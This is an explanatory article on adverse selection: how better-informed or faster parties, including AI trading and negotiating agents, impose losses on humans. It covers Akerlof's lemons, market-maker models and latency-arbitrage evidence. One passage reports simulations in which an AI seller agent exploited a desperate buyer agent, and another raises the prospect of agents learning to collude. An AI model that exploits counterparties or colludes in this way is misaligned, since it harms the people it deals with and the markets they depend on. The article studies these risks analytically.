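# Adverse selection against humans when trading or negotiating with superior AI agents

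## Adverse selection and the ways an AI agent can be the stronger party

Adverse selection is the loss a less-informed party suffers because a better-informed one chooses which deals to make with it. Insurers met the problem early. People who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance, so an insurer that sets its premium for the average person attracts customers who cost more than average. Economists have since found the same pattern in markets for used cars, loans, labor and shares.

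The subject has come up again because of AI agents, software systems that make offers, trades or deals on someone's behalf without that person approving each step. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that Robinhood, a large US trading platform for private customers, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), presented to central bankers that August, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier describes a world in which AI agents learn how people think and respond, while people cannot reliably anticipate the agents. If that happens, AI agents will be the better-informed party in many deals.

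### The definition, and Akerlof's used cars

Take a person who has made an offer that others may accept or ignore. Let V be the person's gain from the deal after paying the price, and let A be the event that the other side accepts. The person faces adverse selection when

E[V | A] < E[V]

or in words, when the expected value of the deal, given that the other side accepted it, is lower than its expected value beforehand. The gap between the two is what the selection costs. E[V | A] need not be negative, since a deal can be worse than it looked and still be worth making.

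The economist George Akerlof analyzed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, whose owners have learned how good they are but whose buyers cannot tell. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize Akerlof shared that year, simplifies the model to two grades of car. To take hypothetical figures, suppose half of all used cars are good and half are lemons. Buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a lemon at $4,000, while owners value them at $8,000 and $3,000, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The average car is worth $7,000 to a buyer, who offers $6,500 and expects to gain $500 (E[V] = +$500). But no owner of a good car will take less than $8,000, so only owners of lemons accept, and the buyer loses $2,500 (E[V | A] = −$2,500). Buyers who foresee this will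 offer between $3,000 and $4,000, so only the lemons sell, and the possible $2,000 gain on each good car is lost.

Akerlof's numerical case is harsher. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above a price of 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, although each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. If both sides had the same information, even if they shared only a guess about quality, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell, for an average gain of 0.5 per car.

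Akerlof thought the same spiral explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance in the years before his article. Raising the premium to match the risk drives away healthier applicants, which raises the risk again. In a 1956 survey he cites, hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 percent of those over 65.

### Losses of other kinds

Several other losses look much like adverse selection to the person who bears them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that a coin toss, instead of the other party, decides whether the deal goes ahead. Only the loss from adverse selection would then disappear. In the used-car example, the buyer would get an average car and the expected $500.

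Moral hazard is the concept closest to adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the usual distinction that moral hazard involves hidden action and adverse selection involves hidden information. A driver who becomes careless once insured is an example of moral hazard, and the carelessness costs the insurer money regardless of how the two came to sign the contract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists the difficulty of separating the two problems in data among the reasons why the results of empirical tests had been ambiguous.

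Adverse selection does not require fraud. Fraud involves deception, and the owner who quietly accepts $6,500 for a lemon has told no lie. Fraud can still set off adverse selection, because sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones drive honest sellers out, and Akerlof uses the lemons model to count these costs of dishonesty. Adverse selection also differs from monopoly pricing, in which the buyer may know exactly what the product is worth and still pay too much because nobody else sells it.

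Larry Harris (2015) points out in *Trading and Electronic Markets* that people who trade shares without useful information pick winners about as often as losers, and that these gains and losses cancel over time. But their losses to better-informed traders add up, because no matching gains offset them.

### How a market with posted prices works

Much of the evidence on stronger and weaker traders comes from financial markets, where one trader posts a price and another decides whether to take it. A market maker, whom Harris calls a dealer, posts a bid, the price at which others can sell, and a higher ask, the price at which they can buy. The difference between the two is the spread. In Harris's example, a dealer buys 100 shares at $20 and sells them at $22, earning $200 on 200 shares traded. That is $1 a share, or half the spread, which is what a single trade costs the customer per share.

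*Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for private investors from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes two basic ways to trade. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best price on offer. It will normally go through, but the price is uncertain. Someone who orders 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00 may get 500 at that price and pay more for the rest. An order's price impact is how far it moves the price against the person who placed it. A limit order is an offer to trade at a stated price or better. A buy order with a $10 limit protects the investor from paying more than $10 per share, but the trade may not happen.

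Traders also differ in why they trade. An informed trader has a better estimate of an asset's value than its current price. An uninformed trader trades for another reason, such as raising cash or hedging a risk, or wrongly believes that they are informed. Harris has a category for people who think they are informed but react to news that the price already reflects. Informed traders cannot profit by trading only with one another. Their profits ultimately come from people willing to pay for what a market gives them, such as cash today, protection from a risk or entertainment.

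*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models adverse selection in trading. A market maker posts a bid and an ask for one share. A customer whose motives the market maker cannot see then buys, sells or leaves, and the market maker revises both prices before the next customer arrives. Anyone who buys at the ask may know that the share is worth more, so each sale is evidence that the market maker's price was too low. A 1971 article published under the pen name Bagehot, quoted in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), had already concluded that a market maker survives only by gaining more from customers who need to trade than it loses to customers who are better informed. It makes those gains through the spread between the bid and the ask, so uninformed traders cover the market maker's losses to informed ones.

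Private investors can also be in the market maker's position without noticing. Someone who leaves a limit order to buy at $10 while the share trades at $10.20 has posted a price. If good news arrives, the share climbs and the order goes unfilled, but if bad news arrives, faster traders sell to the investor at $10 as the share falls to $9.

### Five advantages

"More capable" covers several different things, and they do not all cause adverse selection.

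The most obvious advantage is private information, such as a used-car owner's knowledge of the car. An AI agent acting for a seller, a lender or a repair firm may have records that the customer has never seen. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, in which the provider knows better than the customer what the customer needs, using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one-off dealings, the markets mostly broke down unless liability rules applied or the experts were instructed to prefer efficient outcomes. Private information produces adverse selection in the strict sense whenever its holder can use it to decide which deals to accept. It can also enable other abuses, such as when a repair firm cheats on a deal already made by billing for unneeded work.

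A trader can gain an advantage by being milliseconds faster. Prices of related assets move together, so a fall in the price of Brent crude oil usually means that a US oil contract is about to fall too. Harris describes traders who see the first price drop and sell the second contract to dealers who have not yet changed their bids. Latency arbitrage is trading on a posted price that public news has made out of date, before whoever posted it can withdraw it. The fast trader doesn't need private information or an opinion about oil, but this is still adverse selection in the strict sense, because the trade takes place only when the posted price is wrong. Harris adds that the dealer's loss on each trade tends to be very small, but that such losses happen often.

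An agent may also draw better conclusions from facts that everyone has. For example, two traders may read the same company accounts, but one values the company more accurately. Glosten and Milgrom explicitly allow that their informed traders may simply be people who are unusually good at processing public information, and the market maker loses to them in the same way as to an insider. This is perhaps the most important case for AI, since Brunnermeier's starting point is that AI handles information better, faster and more cheaply than people do. However, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* treats it as an open question how far AI agents can work out what other traders know from watching them buy and sell.

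Knowledge of the counterparty is the hardest of the five to classify. Brunnermeier calls an extreme form of it "asymmetric understanding." In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Raghuram Rajan summarizes this as one party anticipating the other's responses more reliably than the other can anticipate its own. The reporter Ann Saphir described Brunnermeier's example, in which AI may soon be able to predict what central bankers will do before they know it themselves, and trade on it.

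How such knowledge affects the other side depends on what the knowledge is about. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had one AI agent sell to another and varied how much the seller learned about the buyer, from a vague hint of urgency to confirmation that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier. When the information gap was large enough, the seller exploited the buyer, while a moderate gap could make the market fail. A seller who knows that the buyer is desperate can charge more, but the value of the goods doesn't change, so the seller simply gets more of the gain from the trade and the buyer gets less.

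A trader can also profit from knowing someone's mistakes or pending orders. Suppose a large investor posts a limit order to buy at $20, and another trader spots it and buys first at $20.01. If the price rises, the trader keeps the profit and the investor buys nothing. If the price starts to fall, the trader sells to the waiting order at $20 and loses one cent. The investor now buys mainly when the price is about to fall, which is adverse selection in the strict sense. Harris calls this quote matching and notes that it is profitable only for traders who are faster than the people posting the orders. An agent that sells only when it can tell that a customer has overvalued something subjects the customer to the same adverse selection.

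Bargaining skill, the last of the five, only changes how the gain is divided. Suppose the buyer and owner both know that the $10,000 car is good. The owner's reservation price, the worst price at which they would still deal, is $8,000, and the buyer's is $10,000. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is $2,000. An even split gives a price of $9,000. A very good negotiator might get the buyer to pay $9,900, but the buyer would still be $100 better off than with no car. People who know what a thing is worth to them, and who can walk away, cannot lose more than their share of the surplus this way. The buyer who paid $6,500 for a lemon, by contrast, would have been better off not buying.

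### The argument in four premises

The argument for expecting people to lose to superior AI agents has four premises. "People" here includes the institutions that people run, such as pension funds and central banks.

1. Advantage: some AI agents hold a lasting edge over the people they deal with.
2. Selection: the edge lets them deal mainly when the deal is bad for the human.
3. Incidence: competition among the agents does not hand the gain back to people through better prices.
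4. No escape: people cannot avoid the loss by pricing it in, leaving, using their own agents or making rules.

The conclusion is that people lose on average and markets shrink.

Each premise adds a separate condition. The premise about advantage requires a lasting edge, which excludes one that disappears as soon as a rival copies it. If an agent's only lasting edge were in bargaining skill, the premise about selection would be false even though people were getting worse terms. Incidence is the economist's term for who finally bears a cost. Ten agents that all spot the same mispriced share, or all want the same customer, may bid against each other until little profit is left, and the premise about incidence is that people do not receive what the agents give up.

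Leaving the market differs from the other three exits in the premise about escape. Someone who stops trading stops losing to informed traders, but also gives up whatever the trade was for, like the owners of good cars who never sell. Leaving is therefore an escape only for people who lose little by doing without the market. It also explains the second half of the conclusion, because a market shrinks when people decide they would lose more than they gain by staying.

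Brunnermeier comes close to making this argument in his paper, but as a warning about a bad scenario. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers, and he proposes measures to prepare for the worst case. Rajan questions whether the contest will be humans against AI at all, or humans with AI on both sides.

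## How losses to informed traders set the spread and move the price

A market maker's spread has to cover its losses to informed traders. Economists can work out how wide the spread must be, how much each side gains or loses, and whether competition among informed traders reduces the cost.

### The break-even spread

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $110 or $90, and each customer buys or sells one share. A fraction m of customers are informed, meaning they have a signal about the true value that is right with probability q. They buy when the signal points to $110 and sell when it points to $90. The other customers are uninformed and are equally likely to buy or sell.

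If the share is really worth $110, informed customers buy when their signal is right, and half of the uninformed buy anyway. The chance that the next customer buys is therefore

P(buy | 110) = mq + (1 − m)/2

If the share is worth $90, informed customers buy only when their signal is wrong:

P(buy | 90) = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)/2

The two probabilities add up to 1. Since the two values started with equal odds, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then has a simple result. After a purchase, the probability that the share is worth $110 equals P(buy | 110), which is the same as ½ + m(2q − 1)/2. The expected value of a share that a customer has just bought is

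E[V | buy] = 90 + 20 × [½ + m(2q − 1)/2] = 100 + 10m(2q − 1)

This is the break-even ask. A market maker who asked for less would lose money on average, and a competitor would undercut one who asked for more. The same steps for a sale give a bid of 100 − 10m(2q − 1), so the half-spread is 10m(2q − 1). Glosten and Milgrom describe such prices as free of regret because the ask equals what the market maker will think the share is worth after somebody buys it.

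| Informed share of customers | Signal right 60% of the time | Signal always right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | bid $99.80, ask $100.20, spread $0.40 | bid $99.00, ask $101.00, spread $2.00 |
| 40% | bid $99.20, ask $100.80, spread $1.60 | bid $96.00, ask $104.00, spread $8.00 |

The spread is proportional to m(2q − 1), where m is the share of customers who are informed and q is the probability that their signals are right. Quadrupling the number of informed customers makes the spread four times as wide, and improving their signals from 60% accuracy to certainty makes it five times as wide. The spread is $2 whether 10% of customers are always right or 50% of them are right 60% of the time. AI could therefore widen the spread without adding informed traders, by helping the existing ones draw better conclusions from the same company accounts.

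Glosten and Milgrom prove for a much wider range of cases that the ask rises and the bid falls when informed traders become more numerous or better informed. The exact proportionality holds less generally. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives it from a break-even condition and the assumption that the effects of different groups of informed traders add up. In the example, the proportionality also depends on uninformed customers trading at any price. If some of them leave as the spread widens, the market maker has to widen it further.

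### Who pays

Suppose 10% of customers are informed and always right. Each of them buys a share worth $110 for $101 or sells a share worth $90 for $99, gaining $9 either way. Each uninformed customer loses the half-spread of $1 on average. Among 100 customers, the 10 informed ones gain $90 in total, the 90 uninformed ones lose $90, and the market maker breaks even. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (Nakamura, 2026) sets out the same accounts in general form, and the three parties' gains and losses always sum to zero.

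The fourth premise is that people cannot escape the loss. A market maker can, but only by widening the spread, which passes the loss on to uninformed customers who cannot pass it on to anyone else. In *Components of the bid/ask spread*, Glosten and Harris (1988) call the part of the spread that covers this loss the adverse-selection component.

If 40% of customers are informed, everyone trades at worse prices. Each informed customer gains $6 instead of $9, and each uninformed customer loses $4 instead of $1. The fall in informed traders' profits doesn't benefit the uninformed, which suggests that the premise about who bears the losses is right.

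These prices apply only to the first customer. If that customer buys at $104, the market maker raises its estimate of the share's value to $104 and posts a bid of $100.00 and an ask of $106.90. If the next customer also buys, the bid rises to $104.00 and the ask to $108.54. The spread narrows from $8.00 to $6.90 to $4.54 because each trade reveals some of what the informed traders know.

In a similar example, Glosten and Milgrom estimate that doubling the informed share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at any given state of the market maker's beliefs, but cuts the time until the price reflects nearly all the information to about a quarter. Uninformed traders then pay about twice as much per trade on about a quarter as many trades, so as a group they lose about half as much on each piece of news, although those who happen to trade first lose more. This holds only if there is enough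 trading before the news becomes public. If the company announces the news after three trades, uninformed traders will have paid the wider spread and gained little from the faster price adjustment.

The loss also depends on how often someone trades. With a half-spread of $1 on a $100 share, a person who buys and then sells a year later loses about 2% of the investment to the spread. If the person holds the share for 20 years instead, the spread costs about 0.1% a year.

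Real spreads also have to cover a market maker's staff, computers and risk. Glosten and Milgrom suggest a way to separate these costs from adverse selection. When a spread covers only these costs, transaction prices bounce between the bid and the ask, so they tend to fall after they rise. With adverse selection, each purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the value, so there is no reason to expect the price to fall back.

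### When one trader has the information

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, customers trade one share at a time. A capable AI agent would also choose how much to trade, taking into account that a large order reveals what it knows. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models this choice for a single informed trader.

The share's value v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ, which measures how far v typically is from p₀. Only the informed trader knows v. The uninformed traders' orders total u shares, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ that is negative if they sell more than they buy. The informed trader orders x shares without knowing u. Market makers see only the total, x + u, and set the price at the share's expected value given that total.

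Suppose that the price rises by λ dollars for each share of net buying:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The informed trader's expected profit is then (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). An order of this size moves the price, on average, halfway to the true value. Buying more would add shares but raise the price of all of them.

Market makers know that the trader behaves like this. Writing β for 1/(2λ), the number of shares the trader buys for each dollar of mispricing, the standard formula for estimating one normal variable from another gives

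λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Only one positive value of λ satisfies both conditions, and it determines the trader's profit:

λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

expected profit = σᵥσᵤ / 2

Suppose the mean value is $100, σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share. If the share is really worth $110, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of $105 and makes $5,000, which is also the average profit over all possible values. The uninformed traders' expected loss, λσᵤ², is also $5,000. An uninformed person who orders 100 shares moves the price against themselves by 50 cents and loses $50 on average. Ordering ten times as many shares moves the price by $5 and loses $5,000 on average, a hundred times as much.

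Trading halves the variance of the value from 100 to 50, leaving the market makers with a standard deviation of about $7.07, down from $10. The variance halves however much uninformed trading there is. Kyle describes the uninformed orders as camouflage. If σᵤ doubles, the informed trader doubles their own orders too, so their profit doubles and prices are as informative as before.

Better inference raises the price impact and the informed trader's profit, just as it widened the spread. If the trader has only an estimate of the value, the formulas still hold with σᵥ as the standard deviation of that estimate. In the example with values of $110 and $90, a signal that is right 60% of the time leads to estimates of $102 or $98, a standard deviation of $2. In Kyle's model, this cuts the price impact to a tenth of a cent per share and the profit to $1,000, one-fifth of what they were. *Information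 and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) reports a direct link between the two models that Back and Baruch found in 2004. When uninformed orders are small and frequent, the spread is about twice λ times the order size, so the half-spread and the price impact of an order are nearly the same cost.

*The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that no strategy for turning information into orders can make uninformed traders lose more than σᵥσᵤ/2 on average, provided that market makers price each total order correctly given that strategy. Kyle's trader already reaches this limit. In a single round of trading with normally distributed values, a superior AI agent would therefore need better information, or more uninformed orders to hide among, to take more from people. The proof does not cover cases where market makers misjudge the agent's strategy, which could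 result from Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding".

When there are many rounds of trading, Kyle's trader buys gradually. Nobody else has the information, so waiting is safe and the price reaches the true value only at the end.

### Rivals who know the same thing

The premise about incidence holds that competition among AI agents does not hand their gains back to people. Kyle's model can test this once it has more than one informed trader. If N traders all know the true value and each chooses an order independently, their combined profit in a single round is

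σᵥσᵤ√N / (N + 1)

In the numerical example, one informed trader makes $5,000, two make a combined $4,714, and ten make a combined $2,875. Adding a second agent with the same information therefore reduces uninformed traders' losses by less than 6%, so a market with two or three leading AI agents could still be expensive for everyone else.

Repeated trading makes competition much stronger. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) studies several traders who share the same information and can trade on it over many rounds. None of them can wait as Kyle's trader does, because a rival would take the profit first, so they trade aggressively and reveal most of what they know very quickly. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price reflects all their information immediately, and λ falls to zero, so an uninformed order no longer moves the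 price. In that limit the premise about incidence is false, because the agents still know more than people do but cannot profit from it, and uninformed traders trade at the correct price.

Uninformed traders can reduce the price impact of their orders by trading at the same time. In a model by Admati and Pfleiderer, described in lecture notes from Aalto University, concentrated uninformed orders attract more informed traders. Competition among those informed traders lowers the price impact, which draws in still more uninformed orders.

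All of this assumes that the agents compete and do not learn to collude, and that they have nearly identical information. Agents that run on the same model and read the same company filings might come close to that, but agents with their own data would not.

### Rivals who know different things

Suppose each AI agent's forecast equals the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of $10. With the other figures unchanged, Kyle's one-round model gives the following total losses for uninformed traders when the agents share one forecast and when they have separate forecasts with unrelated errors.

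| Number of agents | All share one forecast | Each has its own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,536 | $3,536 |
| 2 | $3,333 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $2,828 | $4,041 |
| 10 | $2,033 | $3,440 |

The figures for separate forecasts come from the formula σᵥσᵤ√(kN) / (2 + k(N − 1)), where k is the fraction of the variance in value that one forecast can explain, here one-half. Adding a second agent with its own forecast increases losses, because the agent brings information that the market makers lack, and this outweighs the effect of its competition with the first agent. Losses don't fall back to the single-agent level until there are nine agents.

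Having different information also changes how agents trade over many rounds. Vives describes a 1996 model by Foster and Viswanathan in which each trader has a separate noisy signal. Each trader can learn more from the pattern of orders than the market makers can, because it can combine the orders with its own signal. Trading aggressively would therefore reveal more to a trader's rivals than to the market makers, so the traders hold back, each hoping that the others will reveal something first. The less their signals have in common, the less information the price reveals.

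Back, Cao and Willard (2000) solved a version of this model with continuous trading and found that, from some date onward, prices can be less informative when informed traders compete than if one trader had held all the information. Near the end of trading, so much information is still private that the market approaches complete illiquidity, meaning that even a small order would move the price a great deal. Someone who had to sell in such a market just before an earnings announcement would get a poor price.

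Whether people do better against several AI agents than against one depends on how much the agents' knowledge overlaps. A single agent with exclusive information can trade on it slowly and keep the profit. Several agents with the same information soon compete away most of that profit, but a few agents with different information may together cost people more than one agent would.

### When information costs money

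In Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, traders get their information free. If information has a cost, competition cannot remove the whole profit from it, because then nobody would pay for it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Everyone starts out alike and can pay an amount c to learn part of a share's future return. Those who do not pay can still learn something from the price, since informed buying raises it. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay, but then the price would reveal nothing and someone could profit by paying.

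The market settles between these extremes at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium." Prices reveal only part of the information, so informed traders can profit enough to cover the cost of acquiring it. This equilibrium requires something to obscure the informed traders' demand. In the model, random variation in the supply of shares does this.

How much stays hidden follows from their equations. Let ρ be the correlation between the price and the part of the return that money can reveal, a the traders' aversion to risk, and n the variance of that part divided by the variance of the part that nobody can know. When some people pay and others do not,

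1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The left side is the share of knowable information that is missing from the price. With ac = 0.05 and n = 1, about 10.5% is missing. Halving the cost of information reduces this to 5.1%. AI that makes financial analysis cheaper lowers c, and AI that makes more of the return predictable raises n, so both make prices more accurate. But the number of informed traders may not rise. Grossman and Stiglitz point out that better information also makes the price reveal more, which reduces the disadvantage of being uninformed.

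They also expect trading volume to fall when information is so cheap that nearly everyone has it. The trades in their model come from differences in belief, which disappear when everyone knows the same thing. So a fall in volume after AI agents arrive would not prove that people had left because they were losing money.

In the model's equilibrium, people who stay uninformed do exactly as well as those who pay for information, after its cost is subtracted. Informed traders' remaining profit pays for their research, and anyone else can buy the same information. This result depends on everyone facing the same price. If one firm's AI agent can produce an analysis for $1,000 that would cost any rival $100,000, rivals will enter only while they expect to earn back their $100,000, so the firm can keep a profit far above its own cost. Competition can return most of the gain to people only if other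 traders can get a comparable analysis at a comparable price.

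## Losing to faster traders on public information

In latency arbitrage, a market maker loses on public news because another trader trades at its out-of-date price before it can cancel. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) gives the standard model. In the models of Glosten and Milgrom and of Kyle, market makers instead lose to traders with private information.

### A race between a cancellation and an order

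In the model, a public signal, such as the price of a closely related futures contract, always gives a share's true value. Trading firms all see the signal at the same instant and can always sell the share for that value. Since nobody has private information, one might expect competition among market makers to drive the spread to zero.

A market maker can lose to other traders on public information even when they are all equally fast, because exchanges process messages one at a time. Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share. One of them acts as the market maker and posts a bid and an ask for one share, each h cents away from its value. A public signal of that value then jumps up by 4 cents. The market maker sends a message to cancel its ask, which is now too low, while the other four firms send orders to buy at it. Only the first message to arrive counts. If the order of arrival is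 random, the market maker cancels in time after one jump in five. After the other four, a rival buys at the old ask, which traders call sniping, and the market maker loses 4 − h cents.

The market maker recovers its losses from investors who trade for reasons of their own and pay h each. Suppose ten of them arrive for every jump. The break-even condition is

10h = 4 − h

The left side is the income from investors between one jump and the next, and the right side is the loss to a successful sniper. The solution is a half-spread of 4/11 of a cent, or about 0.36 cents. With r investors per jump and jumps of J cents, the half-spread is J/(r + 1) cents, so spreads are wide where news causes large or frequent jumps and few investors trade.

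The right side counts a loss in every race, even though a fast market maker wins some, because the market maker must earn at least as much from quoting as it would from sniping. At a half-spread of 0.36 cents, the winning sniper gains 3.64 cents, so each of the four snipers expects to make 0.73 cents per jump. The market maker collects 3.64 cents from investors and expects to lose 2.91, which leaves it the same 0.73 cents. At a narrower spread, it would earn more by sniping. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows that a slow market maker that loses every race breaks even at the same half-spread.

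Sniping also makes large trades expensive. A market maker that offers two shares can be sniped on both, but fewer investors want two. If only one investor per jump wants the second share, the market maker breaks even on it when h = 4 − h. The half-spread on the second share is then 2 cents, more than five times the half-spread on the first.

### Why more competition doesn't help investors

The premise about who bears the cost holds in this model, because competition among fast firms does not lower the cost to investors. With ten fast firms instead of five, each firm expects to make half as much, but investors still pay 0.36 cents because the equation does not include the number of firms.

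Holden and Subrahmanyam reached the opposite result for traders who share the same information because their model has different market rules. In their model, market makers see the total of all orders before setting the price, so rivals who all want to buy push the price up to the true value. On a real exchange, the first sniper buys at the old price regardless of how many others wanted it. Offering to pay more doesn't help, so a trader can beat a rival only by arriving sooner.

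Firms therefore spend the money on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fiber-optic cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete. In the model, all the money firms spend on speed ultimately comes from investors.

Budish and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the prices of a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the median time for which a trader could profit from a gap between the two prices from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

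### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Latency arbitrage is hard to measure with ordinary market data, which record trades and posted orders but not failed attempts. If five firms try to buy the same share and one succeeds, the data contain only one trade.

Aquilina and colleagues got around this with data that the UK's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain every message between traders and the exchange for the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. They include orders that failed because nothing was left to buy and cancellations that came too late.

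The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel orders for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first message. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never exceeded 500.

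The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Fewer than four would be expected by chance. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume.

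Six firms won 82% of the races. They were also the losers in more than 80%, since they were mostly racing each other. They did about 80% of the trading against posted orders in races, but other traders had posted 58% of those orders. The imbalance was larger for four of the six, which traded against other people's orders five times as much as others traded against theirs. This is good evidence for the first two premises, that some traders have an edge over the rest and that it lets them choose trades that are bad for the other side. Nine weeks of data cannot establish how long the edge lasts.

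Even the fastest firms lost money in races on orders they had posted themselves. After counting what they earned from the spread, firms in the top six lost 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on these orders, and other firms lost 1.93. The top six tried to cancel in about 35% of the races that involved their orders, and the others in fewer than 8%. The researchers' best guess is that slower firms rarely try because, by the time they realize a price is out of date, they have already heard that somebody traded on it.

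The winner of a race gained only about £2 on average, or half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. But the gains added up to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, so someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence because of latency arbitrage. Races produced 31% of all price impact, and the researchers estimate that eliminating them would make trading 17% cheaper.

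These figures depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading volume in races | Cost as a share of all trading | Saving in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds) | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
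| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

The longer windows capture races between firms with less equal technology. They still miss traders who saw from the order book that they were too late and sent nothing. Aquilina and colleagues call such cases a gray area between public and private information, because the winner understood the news well before anyone else could act on it.

They put the annual total at about £60 million for UK shares and roughly $5 billion for shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The worldwide figure is much less certain. They applied the London rate to other countries' trading volumes, ignoring differences in how those markets work, and left out futures, bonds and currencies. They conclude that the cost is too small to matter to a household's retirement savings but significant for large investors.

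### Evidence since 2015

The London data are now more than a decade old, and most later studies have had no data on failed messages. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) points out that public data feeds reveal only the winners of races, so there is more racing than the feeds show. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed more than a year of trading in one futures contract on the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other, and the activity just after trades looked like racing. But the study doesn't try to establish why orders arrived so close together, and it doesn't estimate the cost of racing.

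Cryptocurrency markets have sped up too. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second steps of arbitrage trades on two exchanges. On Binance, the most common delay for one major type of these trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. Profits per arbitrage also fell, unlike in the S&P 500 trade. The study suggests that competition increased, but the lower profits could reflect smaller price gaps or smaller trades. They also don't by themselves mean better prices for anyone else.

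Newer evidence comes from dark pools, trading venues that hide orders until they trade. Many dark pools copy their prices from a public exchange, so a delay in copying leaves every waiting order at an old price. In *Sharks in the dark*, a 2023 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aquilina, Foley and colleagues found that trades at these old prices imposed large costs on the traders whose orders were waiting. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within tiny fractions of a second, almost never left orders waiting there. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of trades at old prices.

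That is about as clear a case of adverse selection as real markets provide, although the sums can be small. Aquilina and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that the potential profits in UK dark pools were about £4.2 million a year.

### Why trading became cheaper anyway

Trading became cheaper for most people as computers took over, even though fast traders can impose a cost on everyone else. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 move to automated quotes, which made algorithmic trading easier and was introduced at different times for different stocks. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, summarizes their finding as narrower spreads and more informative quotes. Losses to better-informed traders also fell in the shares of large companies. A program that continually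 updates its prices leaves fewer of them out of date than a person on a trading floor does.

This is consistent with the London results because the two studies make different comparisons. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compared markets with more and less automation, while Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market with the same market without races. Aquilina and colleagues agree that computers made trading cheaper overall, and note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The 17% is a share of the costs that remained. Automation may have saved investors far more than races now cost them, but that doesn't mean the saving depends on the races.

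Averages also combine high-frequency traders who quote prices with those who pick off other traders' outdated quotes. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) separates the two activities and predicts that more opportunities for latency arbitrage will increase picking off and reduce quoting. A faster exchange can help either side. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), Menkveld and Zoican found in a model that greater exchange speed widens spreads only when the ratio of news arrivals to ordinary investor arrivals is high. That ratio also sets the half-spread in the example with 4-cent jumps.

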